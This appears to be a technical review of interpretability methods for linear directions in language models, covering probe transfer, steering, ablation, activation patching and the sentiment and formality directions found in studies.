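Suppose that activations lie along a half-circle as formality increases, with very casual texts at (−1, 0), neutral ones at (0, 1) and very formal ones at (1, 0). The difference in means between the two extremes points along the first axis. Projecting activations onto this direction puts the texts in the right order but distorts the scale. Moving an eighth of a circle from very casual to fairly casual raises the projection by 0.29, while moving another eighth to neutral raises it by 0.71. Moving an activation in a straight line from one extreme to the other takes it through (0, 0),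 where no text lies.

Comparing neighbouring levels shows the bend. Neutral minus casual is (1, 1) and formal minus neutral is (1, −1), so two steps along the same scale are at right angles. Their cosine similarity is 0, whereas on a straight line it would be 1. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes such cases generally, treating linear concepts as directions in the flat plane that touches a curved surface at a point, which tilts as the surface bends. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) similarly found that when models predicted numbers, a probe could read a property of the prediction locally, but a single straight direction was often inadequate over the whole range.

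On a circle, the difference in means depends on how the researcher divides the points into groups. If the seven days are evenly spaced, subtracting the working-week mean from the weekend mean gives a direction on which Saturday and Sunday score 0.90, Friday and Monday 0.22, Tuesday and Thursday −0.62, and Wednesday −1. These scores separate the groups perfectly and look like a sensible scale of closeness to the weekend. A reader who saw only the scores couldn't tell that the days form a circle, or distinguish Friday from Monday.

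A plane is probably the more relevant case for warmth and hostility. Psychologists often describe an emotion by its valence (how pleasant it is) and its arousal (how excited the person feels). *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) computed vectors for named emotions and had the model rate each emotion on both scales. Projections of the vectors onto fitted axes correlated with those ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, and the emotions formed a rough circle. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that found that valence and arousal also organise emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

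Now suppose one researcher compares cheerful messages, at (1, 1), with cold ones, at (−1, −1). Another compares calm, friendly messages, at (1, −1), with angry ones, at (−1, 1). Both would call the result a direction for warmth as opposed to hostility. The differences are (2, 2) and (2, −2), which are at right angles. A probe from one study would therefore fail on the other's prompts, even though neither researcher made a mistake or picked up a confound in the usual sense.

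### Three reasons why a direction may not transfer

A direction estimated in one context can work poorly in another because the model encodes the concept differently there, because the direction reflects a confound, or because the researcher had too few prompts to estimate it well.

Suppose that making a text formal shifts the activation by **m** + **k**ᵢ in context *i*, where **m** is the same in every context and **k**ᵢ is specific to context *i*. Let **m** have length 1 and each **k**ᵢ length 2, with all these vectors at right angles to each other, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The shifts in any two contexts then have a cosine similarity of 0.2.

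| Direction tested in a new context | AUC |
|---|---|
| Shift from one other context | 0.74 |
| Average shift from ten other contexts | 0.88 |
| Shared part **m** | 0.92 |
| Shift computed in the new context itself | Almost 1 |

So a direction can transfer poorly between two contexts even if they share a useful component. Averaging over many contexts recovers that component because the **k**ᵢ partly cancel. Yang and colleagues also prove that, in very wide networks, the non-linear steps weaken the alignment between contexts, and they found evidence of the same effect in the language model Gemma 4.

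A confound can produce the same table. If a property accompanies formality in context *i* and adds **k**ᵢ, as topic did earlier, the computed difference is also **m** + **k**ᵢ. Cosines and transfer scores can't distinguish this from a **k**ᵢ that is part of the encoding. Balancing the property against formality within each context can distinguish them, because it removes **k**ᵢ only if the confound produced it.

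Sampling error also lowers cosines. With ten prompts per group in 768 dimensions, the computed direction in the earlier example had a cosine of 0.31 with the true one. Two such directions from separate sets of prompts would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with each other, even if the model encoded the concept identically in both sets. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) checks for this by splitting the topics of a set of sentiment pairs into two halves, computing a direction from each half, and taking the cosine between them. If the two halves of one context have a cosine of only 0.5, a cosine of 0.45 between two contexts is close to the highest we could expect.

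Context can also move both groups without changing the direction between them. Gupta and colleagues placed all seven weekdays after the same snippets of web text. A given day's activations scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius from snippet to snippet, but when the researchers subtracted the shift common to all seven days, the scatter fell to 0.23. In such a case, a fixed threshold would fail even though the direction still separated the groups. AUC computed within the new context avoids this problem because it uses no threshold.

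### CARE: a shared direction and a residual for each context

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, built a method around the split between shared and context-specific parts. They label every training prompt with its context, which they call an environment, and fit a shared direction **w**₀ together with a residual **r**_z for each context *z*, at a right angle to **w**₀. The score of an activation **a** is

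$$c=\mathbf{w}_0\cdot\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{r}_z\cdot\mathbf{a}+b$$

The probability that the concept is present rises with *c*. For a prompt from an unknown context, one drops the middle term and uses only the shared direction. An optional penalty discourages a shared direction that works much better in some contexts than in others.

One test concerned grammatical number, meaning whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The contexts were simple phrases, such as "The grandfather", and phrases with a relative clause, such as "The grandfather that the father visits". In training, 95% of the singular subjects were in simple phrases and 95% of the plural ones had a relative clause. A classifier that used only sentence structure would score 95%. It would score 50% on a test set where structure was unrelated to number, and 5% on one where the pattern was reversed.

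The other test used toxic and benign statements about demographic groups. In training, 65% of the statements were about LGBTQ people and 5% were about each of seven other groups. In the shifted test sets, 65% of the statements were about each of those seven groups in turn.

| Task and model | Test set | Difference in means | Logistic probe | CARE, shared only | CARE, shared plus residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
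| Number, GPT-2 (layer 10) | As in training | 93.3% | 93.2% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| | Balanced | 50.0% | 56.6% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| | Reversed | 6.0% | 19.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| Number, Ministral 3B | As in training | 93.3% | 92.9% | 99.0% | 93.3% |
| | Balanced | 50.0% | 50.5% | 89.7% | 50.0% |
| | Reversed | 6.0% | 7.2% | 79.4% | 6.1% |
| Toxicity, Ministral 3B | As in training | 78.3% | 78.4% | 87.2% | 79.8% |
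| | Another group dominant | 69.4% | 72.6% | 79.0% | 73.2% |

For grammatical number, the difference in means scores almost exactly the same as a classifier that sees only sentence structure. It fails because it picks up sentence structure, a confound, instead of number. The activations of these two models did encode number in a form that transfers, since CARE's shared direction was right about 80% of the time or more on the reversed sets.

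The residuals are harder to interpret. In Ministral 3B, adding them brought the accuracy back to 93.3%, 50.0% and 6.1%, which is again the pattern that indicates sentence structure. Each context has its own residual, so a residual can predict the label from the context by adding roughly the same amount to every prompt from that context. A context-specific residual therefore may not encode the concept in a context-specific way.

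Karlekar and colleagues propose testing whether a direction stays the same across contexts by giving each prompt the residual from a different context and measuring how much accuracy falls. They tried this on partly artificial data in which they had chosen the concept's structure. Accuracy barely changed when the residuals contained no information about the concept, but fell sharply when the two contexts had conflicting directions.

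The best evidence for a shared toxicity component comes from tests on five groups absent from training, among them Muslims and Native Americans. The shared direction had the highest average accuracy on these groups in all three combinations of model and layer, and ranked first in 11 of the 15 comparisons. All the statements came from one dataset, so cues common to that dataset may have raised its accuracy.

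These results also suggest another explanation for scores below chance, which some researchers take as a sign that a concept is present but encoded in another direction. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) draws this conclusion about whether answers are correct. Probes trained on one question set had an AUC of 0.18 to 0.47 on another, where a newly fitted probe reached 0.99, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.08. But the difference in means for grammatical number also scored far below chance, because a confound was reversed. A newly fitted probe could reach 0.99 by picking up a confound in the second question set.

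### A read-out that works everywhere may still combine separate encodings

Truthfulness has the most thorough transfer tests so far. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, one for each of five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other kinds. The probes mostly failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with the user (AUC of about 0.55).

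A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has general truth directions alongside specific ones, and that poor transfer between two domains does not rule out a general direction. The second conclusion is right, as the invented example with **m** and **k**ᵢ shows, but the first needs more evidence. If one domain encoded truth only along the first axis and another only along the second, the direction (1, 1) would separate true from false statements in both, although the two encodings had nothing in common. In thousands of dimensions, a probe can combine many unrelated directions in this way. To show that the encodings have a shared part, the probe must also do well on a domain left out of its training.

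Their evidence for domain-specific directions is stronger. After they removed four general directions from the activations, new probes were still accurate on the domain they were trained on, but their accuracy fell towards chance on the others.

Ying and colleagues also found a better predictor of transfer than the ordinary cosine. For probe directions **w**_A and **w**_B and the covariance Σ of the test activations, it is

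$$\cos_\Sigma(\mathbf{w}_A,\mathbf{w}_B)=\frac{\mathbf{w}_A^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_B}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_A^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_A}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_B^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_B}}$$

The correlation between the two probes' scores on the test prompts accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Some of this fit is guaranteed, because a probe whose scores closely follow those of an accurate probe must be fairly accurate too. But the result shows that a low cosine between two formality probes can be misleading, because the probes may differ mainly along axes on which real prompts hardly vary.

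### A direction can reverse during a conversation

All these tests compare separate sets of prompts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a direction keeps its meaning from one turn of a conversation to the next.

They worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They collected generic yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. "Yes" was the factual answer to half of them, so that a probe couldn't score well just by telling "yes" from "no". They gave the model each question with each answer, recorded the activation at the answer token, and trained a logistic probe to separate factual answers from false ones.

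To follow the direction through a conversation, they placed the questions after more and more of it and computed a margin:

$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\big[\phi(q_i,a_i^{+})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{-})\big]$$

Here φ is the probe's score, *a*ᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question *q*ᵢ, and *a*ᵢ⁻ is the false one. If the factual answer scores 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5. If they later score −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3. A shift that changes both scores by the same amount cancels out.

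The simplest conversation began with an instruction that it was "opposite day", followed by two examples of reversed answers. On held-out science questions, the margin shrank after the instruction and turned negative after the examples, so false answers lay on the "factual" side. A direction for ethical answers also reversed. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe may have learned which answer the model is supposed to give, which in ordinary use is also the factual one.

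They therefore trained a new probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day conversation, and labelled the answers by the facts in both cases, so the direction had to separate factual from false answers even when the model was answering falsely. They tested it on two prewritten conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model talks enthusiastically about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

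For generic questions, the margin stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", it turned negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Factual answers with no earlier conversation | On opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
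| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

Particular statements moved along the axis, but the axis itself cannot simply have flipped, because generic answers still fell on the correct sides at the same point in the same conversation. One explanation is that the direction tracks what the character now speaking would hold to be true. In a debate between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the side the model was playing. Stories on similar themes that were clearly framed as science fiction had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues also favour role-play as the explanation over a change in what the model "believes".

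The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. The study covers only a few conversations, but it shows that adding one difficult context to the training prompts does not make a direction safe to use in other contexts.

The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues steered with a different direction, taken just before the answer, which predicted whether the answer would be "yes". With no earlier conversation, pushing along it made "yes" more likely for the chakra questions. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "no" more likely. In the consciousness conversation, it kept its usual effect.

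A direction for agreeing with a policy could have the same problem, since a model may argue as a campaigner for several turns. A hard test for tone would be a conversation that changes how people hear the words, such as old friends trading elaborate insults. If a hostility direction still scored those insults as hostile, it would be tracking wording more than tone.

### Further training can turn the direction

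Further training can also change the direction. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained further with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, using the same 400 reasoning and recall prompts for both. Reasoning and recall prompts still separated with an AUC of 1.00 in the new version. But the difference in means between them had an average cosine of 0.45 with the original model's at the same layer, and 0.17 at the layer where the two differed most.

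Sampling error explains little of this, because both directions came from the same prompts. The result therefore shows that a model can keep a distinction while the direction that encodes it changes. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because a classifier given only the words of the prompts reached an AUC of 0.99. Anyone using a tone direction should recompute it for each new version of the model.

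### The pattern that would support one direction for tone

Suppose a researcher has casual, neutral and formal prompts from eight contexts, such as letters, reviews, chat and recipes, with topic and length balanced within each context. If formality has one direction, directions computed from different contexts should be about as similar as directions computed from two halves of the same context. A direction computed from seven contexts should separate the eighth context's prompts by formality almost as well as a direction computed from the eighth itself. The change in activations from casual to neutral should point the same way as the change from neutral to formal.

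*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) used probes to detect whether a model agrees with a position. It trained them on four domains and tested them on a fifth, and it also tested them across different ways of framing the question.

Other patterns would call for a different claim:

| Result | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Directions from single contexts transfer badly, but one from many contexts works on a context left out | A shared component with context-specific parts |
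| A joint direction works only on the contexts used to fit it | Separate encodings that the probe has combined |
| Transfer fails until the researcher balances some other property | A confound |
| Contexts agree, but the steps between levels point different ways | A curve |
| The direction works on single prompts and reverses late in a conversation | A related property, such as what suits the current role |

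Judging by the results for truthfulness and toxicity, tone most likely has a shared component plus context-specific parts. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* looks for such parts around a shared sentiment direction. A paper that finds this pattern should report how much of the shift the shared component accounts for. In the invented example with **m** and **k**ᵢ, the shared direction had an AUC of 0.92 in every context but made up only a fifth of the squared length of each shift.

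## Does the model use the direction?

A probe can detect information that no later layer uses. Suppose a layer's activations had only two numbers, and later layers used only the first. Formality could change the second number a lot without affecting the reply, and a probe at that layer would still separate formal from casual prompts perfectly.

Parts of real networks discard some of the information they compute. Each layer of GPT-2 small contains an MLP, a block that computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768 before adding them to the residual stream. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that the compression discards at least 2,304 dimensions, so information wholly in those dimensions never leaves the block. In the residual stream after layer 8, they found no direction that all the later components ignore, but the effect of a tone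 direction there on the reply can still range from large to negligible.

Elazar and colleagues removed several kinds of grammatical information from BERT's activations and measured how well the model still filled in missing words. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) reports their finding that BERT relied on parts of speech, syntactic relations and types of names to varying degrees.

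### Steering, ablation and interchange

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers alter the activation while the model runs and let the remaining layers finish the computation. They alter it in three main ways.

Steering adds the same push to every activation, whatever the prompt:

$$\mathbf{a}'=\mathbf{a}+\alpha\,\mathbf{u}$$

If adding the direction to an activation makes the reply more formal, the later layers can respond to that direction. They may not do so in ordinary use, because the addition can move the activation further along the direction than any prompt does. For example, a later layer might respond only to projections above 20, when no real prompt produces one above 8.

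Ablation gives every prompt the same projection, usually the average over both groups. With **μ** as the average activation,

$$\mathbf{a}'=\mathbf{a}-\big[(\mathbf{a}-\boldsymbol{\mu})\cdot\mathbf{u}\big]\,\mathbf{u}$$

If the model then stops matching the prompt's formality, its output depended on this component. If the output doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may also store the information elsewhere, or other components may compensate.

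Interchange, also known as activation patching, uses a matched pair of prompts. It gives the casual prompt the projection of its formal version and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

$$\mathbf{a}_{\text{casual}}'=\mathbf{a}_{\text{casual}}+\big(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{a}_{\text{formal}}-\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{a}_{\text{casual}}\big)\,\mathbf{u}$$

In the invented letters, the casual letter about a parking fine was at (2, 2), with a projection of 2.8, and the formal one was at (5, 6), with a projection of 7.8. Moving (2, 2) by 5 along **u** = (0.6, 0.8) takes it to (5, 6), so swapping the projections reproduces the whole change in the activation from rewriting the letter. The two refund letters have the same projection, so swapping it changes nothing, even though rewriting the refund letter moved the activation just as far.

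Steering and ablation can lead to different conclusions about whether a model uses a direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) tested both on the language of the reply, which is easy to check. In the Chinese-to-English tests on Qwen 3.5-2B, a small model, 89% of the characters in unaltered replies were Chinese. Steering towards English at layer 18 reduced this to 0.3%, and steering worked across a broad range of layers. Ablating the language direction in the early and middle layers left the share close to 89%, but ablating it at the last layer, the 24th, reduced it to 18%. So at some layers, steering could apparently switch the language even though the replies did not depend on the direction there. Srivastav interprets the drop at the last layer as a fallback to English, not as proof that the model needs this one direction to represent language.

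### How much of the effect passes through the direction

Interchange can also quantify how much a direction contributes. In this invented example, a researcher takes a casual prompt and its formal rewrite and measures the log-odds that the model continues with "purchase" rather than "buy".

| Change | Rise in the log-odds of "purchase" |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the prompt from casual to formal | 2.0 |
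| Swap the whole activation at one layer, last token only | 1.5 |
| Swap only its projection onto the formality direction | 0.6 |
| Swap only its projection onto a random direction | 0.05 |

Rewriting the prompt raises the log-odds of "purchase" by 2.0, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. Swapping only the projection onto the direction raises the log-odds by 0.6, so the direction mediates about 30% of the effect. The random direction accounts for 2.5%.

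The 30% applies to one token at one layer. Swapping the whole activation there gives only 1.5, so part of the effect reaches the output through earlier tokens, which later layers can still attend to. The direction accounts for 40% of the effect that passes through this activation.

These shares don't have to add up to 100%, because the later layers are not linear. Running the swap both ways is useful because putting the casual projection into the formal prompt might lower the log-odds by 0.9 instead of 0.6. With many pairs of prompts, dividing one average shift by the other is safer than averaging the ratios, because a pair whose rewrite barely affects the output can produce a very large ratio.

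Researchers can also swap several directions at once to estimate how many the model uses, which they can't do by steering along one direction. *The Confidence Manifold* did this with correct and incorrect answers in five models. Swapping one to five dimensions had the greatest effect, and swapping 32 had a weaker effect in four of the models.

### Controls

The random swap in the table is a weak control because it hardly moves the activation. In 4,096 dimensions, projecting the shift from a casual prompt to its formal version onto a random direction leaves only about 1/64 of the shift's length. If projecting it onto the formality direction leaves half, the formality swap moves the activation about 32 times as far as the random swap. A fair comparison moves the activation the same distance along both directions.

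Srivastav did this for steering. A push towards Chinese at layer 18 gave replies in which 99.4% of the characters were Chinese, while an equally long push in a random direction gave 2.7%. This rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that size switches the language. Other explanations need other controls:

| Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Random directions, with pushes of equal length | Any disturbance of this size has the effect |
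| Directions computed from shuffled labels | Any difference between two groups of these prompts has the effect |
| Directions for related concepts, such as politeness | The effect belongs to something broader than formality |
| Off-target measures, such as topic, length and accuracy | The push changes much else besides formality |
| Fluency | The push has damaged the text, and the formality score is meaningless |
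| A range of strengths | The effect appears only far outside the range of real prompts |

Shuffled labels are usually a stricter control than random directions, because they produce directions along which real prompts vary. Measuring off-target effects matters most when the direction may include a confound. If a "formality" direction also partly encodes business topics, pushing activations along it may well make replies more formal, but it may also make them mention invoices and contracts.

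Fluency should be reported alongside steering strength, as Srivastav's test on 200 science questions illustrates. Without steering, Qwen 3.5-2B answered 92.0% correctly. With moderate steering, it reasoned in Chinese 98% of the time and its score fell to 80.5%, mostly because some replies lacked a properly formatted answer. Someone who measured only the language would have chosen strong steering, which produced Chinese reasoning in every reply but no valid answers.

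A natural unit for a push's strength is the average gap between the two groups' projections, so one unit moves a typical casual prompt to where a typical formal one lies. Srivastav used this unit and found that a push of one unit at layer 20 was enough to turn Spanish into Chinese. The comparison with random directions used a push of five units. Its result is strong evidence that the model can respond to the direction, but weaker evidence about what happens within the normal range.

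### Replacing a value works better than deleting it

An intervention should change the property it targets and nothing else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well several methods do this. They gave BERT sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy", and altered the activation at the gap to change or delete the subject's grammatical number. They then used separately trained probes to check the altered activation for the subject's number and for the number of the nearby noun "keys", which should have stayed the same.

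Completeness measures how close the first reading comes to its intended value, and selectivity measures how little the second one moves. (This is different from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which concerns probes.) Both run from 0 to 1, and Canby and colleagues combine them into a reliability score:

$$R=\frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

| Method, at the last layer | Completeness *C* | Selectivity *S* | Reliability *R* |
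|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the number, linear (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Replace the number, non-linear (best of three) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Delete the number, linear (INLP) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Delete the number, linear (RLACE) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so the difference between them comes from replacing the value instead of deleting it. BERT normally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time. After AlterRep, it almost always chose the wrong one, as we would expect if BERT uses the grammatical number that AlterRep replaced.

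Canby and colleagues suggest that deletion does badly because every English noun has a grammatical number, so the altered activation corresponds to no possible sentence. Their completeness measure may also exaggerate the problem, because it gives deletion a full score only if the probe gives even odds for singular and plural. If the probe gave every altered activation the same 90% chance of being singular, its answers would contain no information about the original subject, yet completeness would be only 0.2. Deletion may make more sense for tone than for number, because a letter can fall between formal and informal.

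The non-linear methods were more reliable than AlterRep in the first nine of BERT's twelve layers. If the same is true of tone, a linear swap that fails at a middle layer may not have changed the model's representation of tone. The failure would then be weak evidence about whether the model uses that representation.

### The interpretability illusion

Even a successful swap can mislead. Makelov and colleagues show how with a toy network that takes a number *x*, computes three hidden numbers (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs

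$$0\times h_1+2\times h_2+1\times h_3=x$$

The first hidden number does not affect the output. The second would, but it is always 0. The signal passes through the third.

Swapping input 5's component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 into input 1 changes the hidden numbers for input 1 from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), leaving the third number unchanged. The output becomes 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as for input 5. The two inputs differ along this direction only because of the disconnected first number. The direction looks as if it carried the signal because the swap turns that difference into a change in the second number, which is normally dormant.

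Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The model is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". It does this using information about which name came first. The researchers used distributed alignment search, which looks for the direction along which swapping in the value from another prompt best produces the intended change in output. They applied it to the MLP at layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and to the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, as a percentage of the original preference. Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

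| What they swapped | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three swaps work, so the model seems to use the direction there. In the MLP, most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole activation does nothing useful. Even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, the search could find a direction with an effect stronger than 46.7%, which is evidence against the idea that the search discovers what the MLP has learned.

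Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the activations real inputs produce will usually vary partly along disconnected directions, so a good direction can have a disconnected part. They also argue that the test rejects good directions. In the toy network, the third hidden number is the true route, with direction (0, 0, 1). They subtract its disconnected part, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

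That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a swap with a vector of length one, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length one brings the output back to 5, so the good direction passes the test. But the misleading direction then passes too, because the output of this network depends on the hidden numbers along only one direction, and removing the disconnected part of either vector leaves that direction. We therefore can't use this toy network to tell whether the test works.

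Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They count the MLP swap as a failure to find anything because it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this task, so one that shifts the preference by nearly half still matters. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only force one particular answer. The experiment with names avoids this problem because it tested the direction on new names and sentence templates.

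The two groups agree about the residual stream, where swapping one direction flipped the answer in about 75% of cases in one study and 70% in the other. This is reassuring for work on tone, which mostly uses the residual stream. A difference in means is also less likely to have the problem than a direction found by optimising the output, because it matches a shift that real prompts produce. Swapping the whole activation is an easy first check for a direction found by optimisation.

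### Steering can work on average and fail on many prompts

Early reports of steering often gave average effects. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual prompts and found that steering often had the opposite of the intended effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* explains that this was partly because models favour particular answers, such as "A" over "B", even when the training examples are balanced. How well steering worked also varied by behaviour, in much the same way in both models Tan and colleagues tested, so it seemed to depend more on the dataset than on the model.

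Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test with Llama 2 7B on 36 datasets of questions about behaviour, personality and attitudes. For each question, they measured how far steering shifted the model towards the intended one of two answers. Steering helped on average, but it shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, and a vector with no consistent effect would be expected to produce 50%.

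An average can easily hide the prompts that steering moves the wrong way. If steering raises a formality score by 3 on two-thirds of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average is still a gain of about 1.67. Researchers can report the share of prompts that move the wrong way in one more line.

Separation between the groups helps predict which vectors will work. Braun and colleagues found that steering was stronger and more reliable where the two groups overlapped less along the difference in means. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 datasets. They defined steerability as the slope of the model's preference for the intended answer as the push gets stronger. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

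$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\|\boldsymbol{\mu}_1-\boldsymbol{\mu}_0\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_0}$$

The ratio's numerator is the squared length of the difference in means, and its denominator is the total variance within the two groups, summed over all axes. For two random groups of *n* independent prompts, the ratio is about 1/*n*, which gives a floor for comparison. The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76, so it accounted for a little over half of the variation in steerability.

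Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction. In these activations, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference in means matched that direction. This suggests that steering often fails because the researcher estimated the direction poorly, in which case the failure is weak evidence that the model does not use the concept. However, the results are correlations from multiple-choice questions, and they did not test whether free-form text stays fluent when steered with the same vectors.

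### Different vectors can have the same effect

Pushes in very different directions can also have the same effect, so a successful push does not identify a unique direction. If a formality score equals the first of two activation values, the pushes (1, 3) and (1, −3) both raise it by 1, although their cosine similarity is −0.8. Braun and colleagues computed steering vectors from the same questions in seven prompt formats. The vectors steered about equally well, but their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

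Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is unavoidable. For a small push **v**, the change in the model's output scores is approximately α*J***v**, where the matrix *J* describes how sensitive each score is to each number in the activation. If *J***v**₀ = 0 for some other vector **v**₀, then

$$J(\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{v}_0)=J\mathbf{v}$$

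and no output can distinguish **v** from **v** + **v**₀.

They tested formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in two models. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector barely changed how strongly the replies showed the trait. Differences in means and principal components also gave similar trait scores, although their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. (Two vectors would also score alike if neither had much effect, so this comparison needs each vector's effect relative to no steering.)

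The experiments support a weaker conclusion than the theory does. The added vectors did not satisfy *J***v**₀ = 0, because they changed the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering for formality moved the next-token scores by a distance of 119, and adding an equally long vector at right angles to the steering vector moved them by another 64. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the figures were 44 and 41. The extra vector changed what the model was going to write, but a classifier still rated the replies as about equally formal. We would expect the same from a random direction if most directions have little to do with formality.

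A formality score cannot identify the direction that the model uses, but comparing full outputs can rule out many candidates. Interchange rules out more, because it also requires real prompts to differ along the direction.

How a researcher computes the direction can still affect the output. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reflected activations along a direction, so that a projection 3 above the average became 3 below it. Reflecting along a difference in means changed the output significantly more than reflecting along a logistic probe's direction. This makes sense if the difference in means is the displacement that the concept produces and the probe only detects it. But a principal component sometimes works better. With pushes of matched size, Srivastav switched English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases using a principal component and in 11.2% using a difference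 in means.

### Side effects

Steering a model along a formality direction may change much more than formality. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured such side effects for 67 behaviours, such as concision, thoroughness and taking the initiative, in three models. They steered each behaviour for which they had a working direction, and had another language model score the replies on all 67. Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant. A typical significant side effect moved a score by 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

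Steering tended to make replies either more elaborate or more terse, and this pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these side effects. This matters for tone because a judge may rate a longer, more careful reply as more formal. A researcher could test for this by comparing steered and unsteered replies of the same length, although Ong and colleagues found that length alone explained at most 19% of the side effects.

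Comparing directions before steering is a poor way to predict side effects. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other significantly, 18% to 26% had opposite effects like these. Cosine similarity cannot predict this difference because it is the same whichever of the two behaviours is steered. The best of several similarity measures explained only 23% of the variation in side effects. Steering towards formality may therefore make replies colder even if the formality direction is at right angles to the warmth direction.

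## What has been found for tone?

The feeling a text describes and its tone can vary independently. A writer can describe a grieving widow in dry, official prose, or a broken printer in a tone of despair. Most of the well-known results concern the feeling described, either whether a text reports something good or bad or which emotion a character has. Fewer studies hold the content fixed and vary only the tone, and most of those are about formality.

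### The sentiment direction

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, an early and thorough study, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) identified a direction for positive and negative sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models. They filled the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" with positive or negative words and recorded the activation at the adjective. They computed the direction in five ways, including a difference in means, a logistic probe and distributed alignment search.

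In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. Tigges and colleagues take this as a sign that all five approximate a single direction. The template also made agreement likely, because the prompts differed in only two words and so had little of the uneven noise that makes these methods produce different directions.

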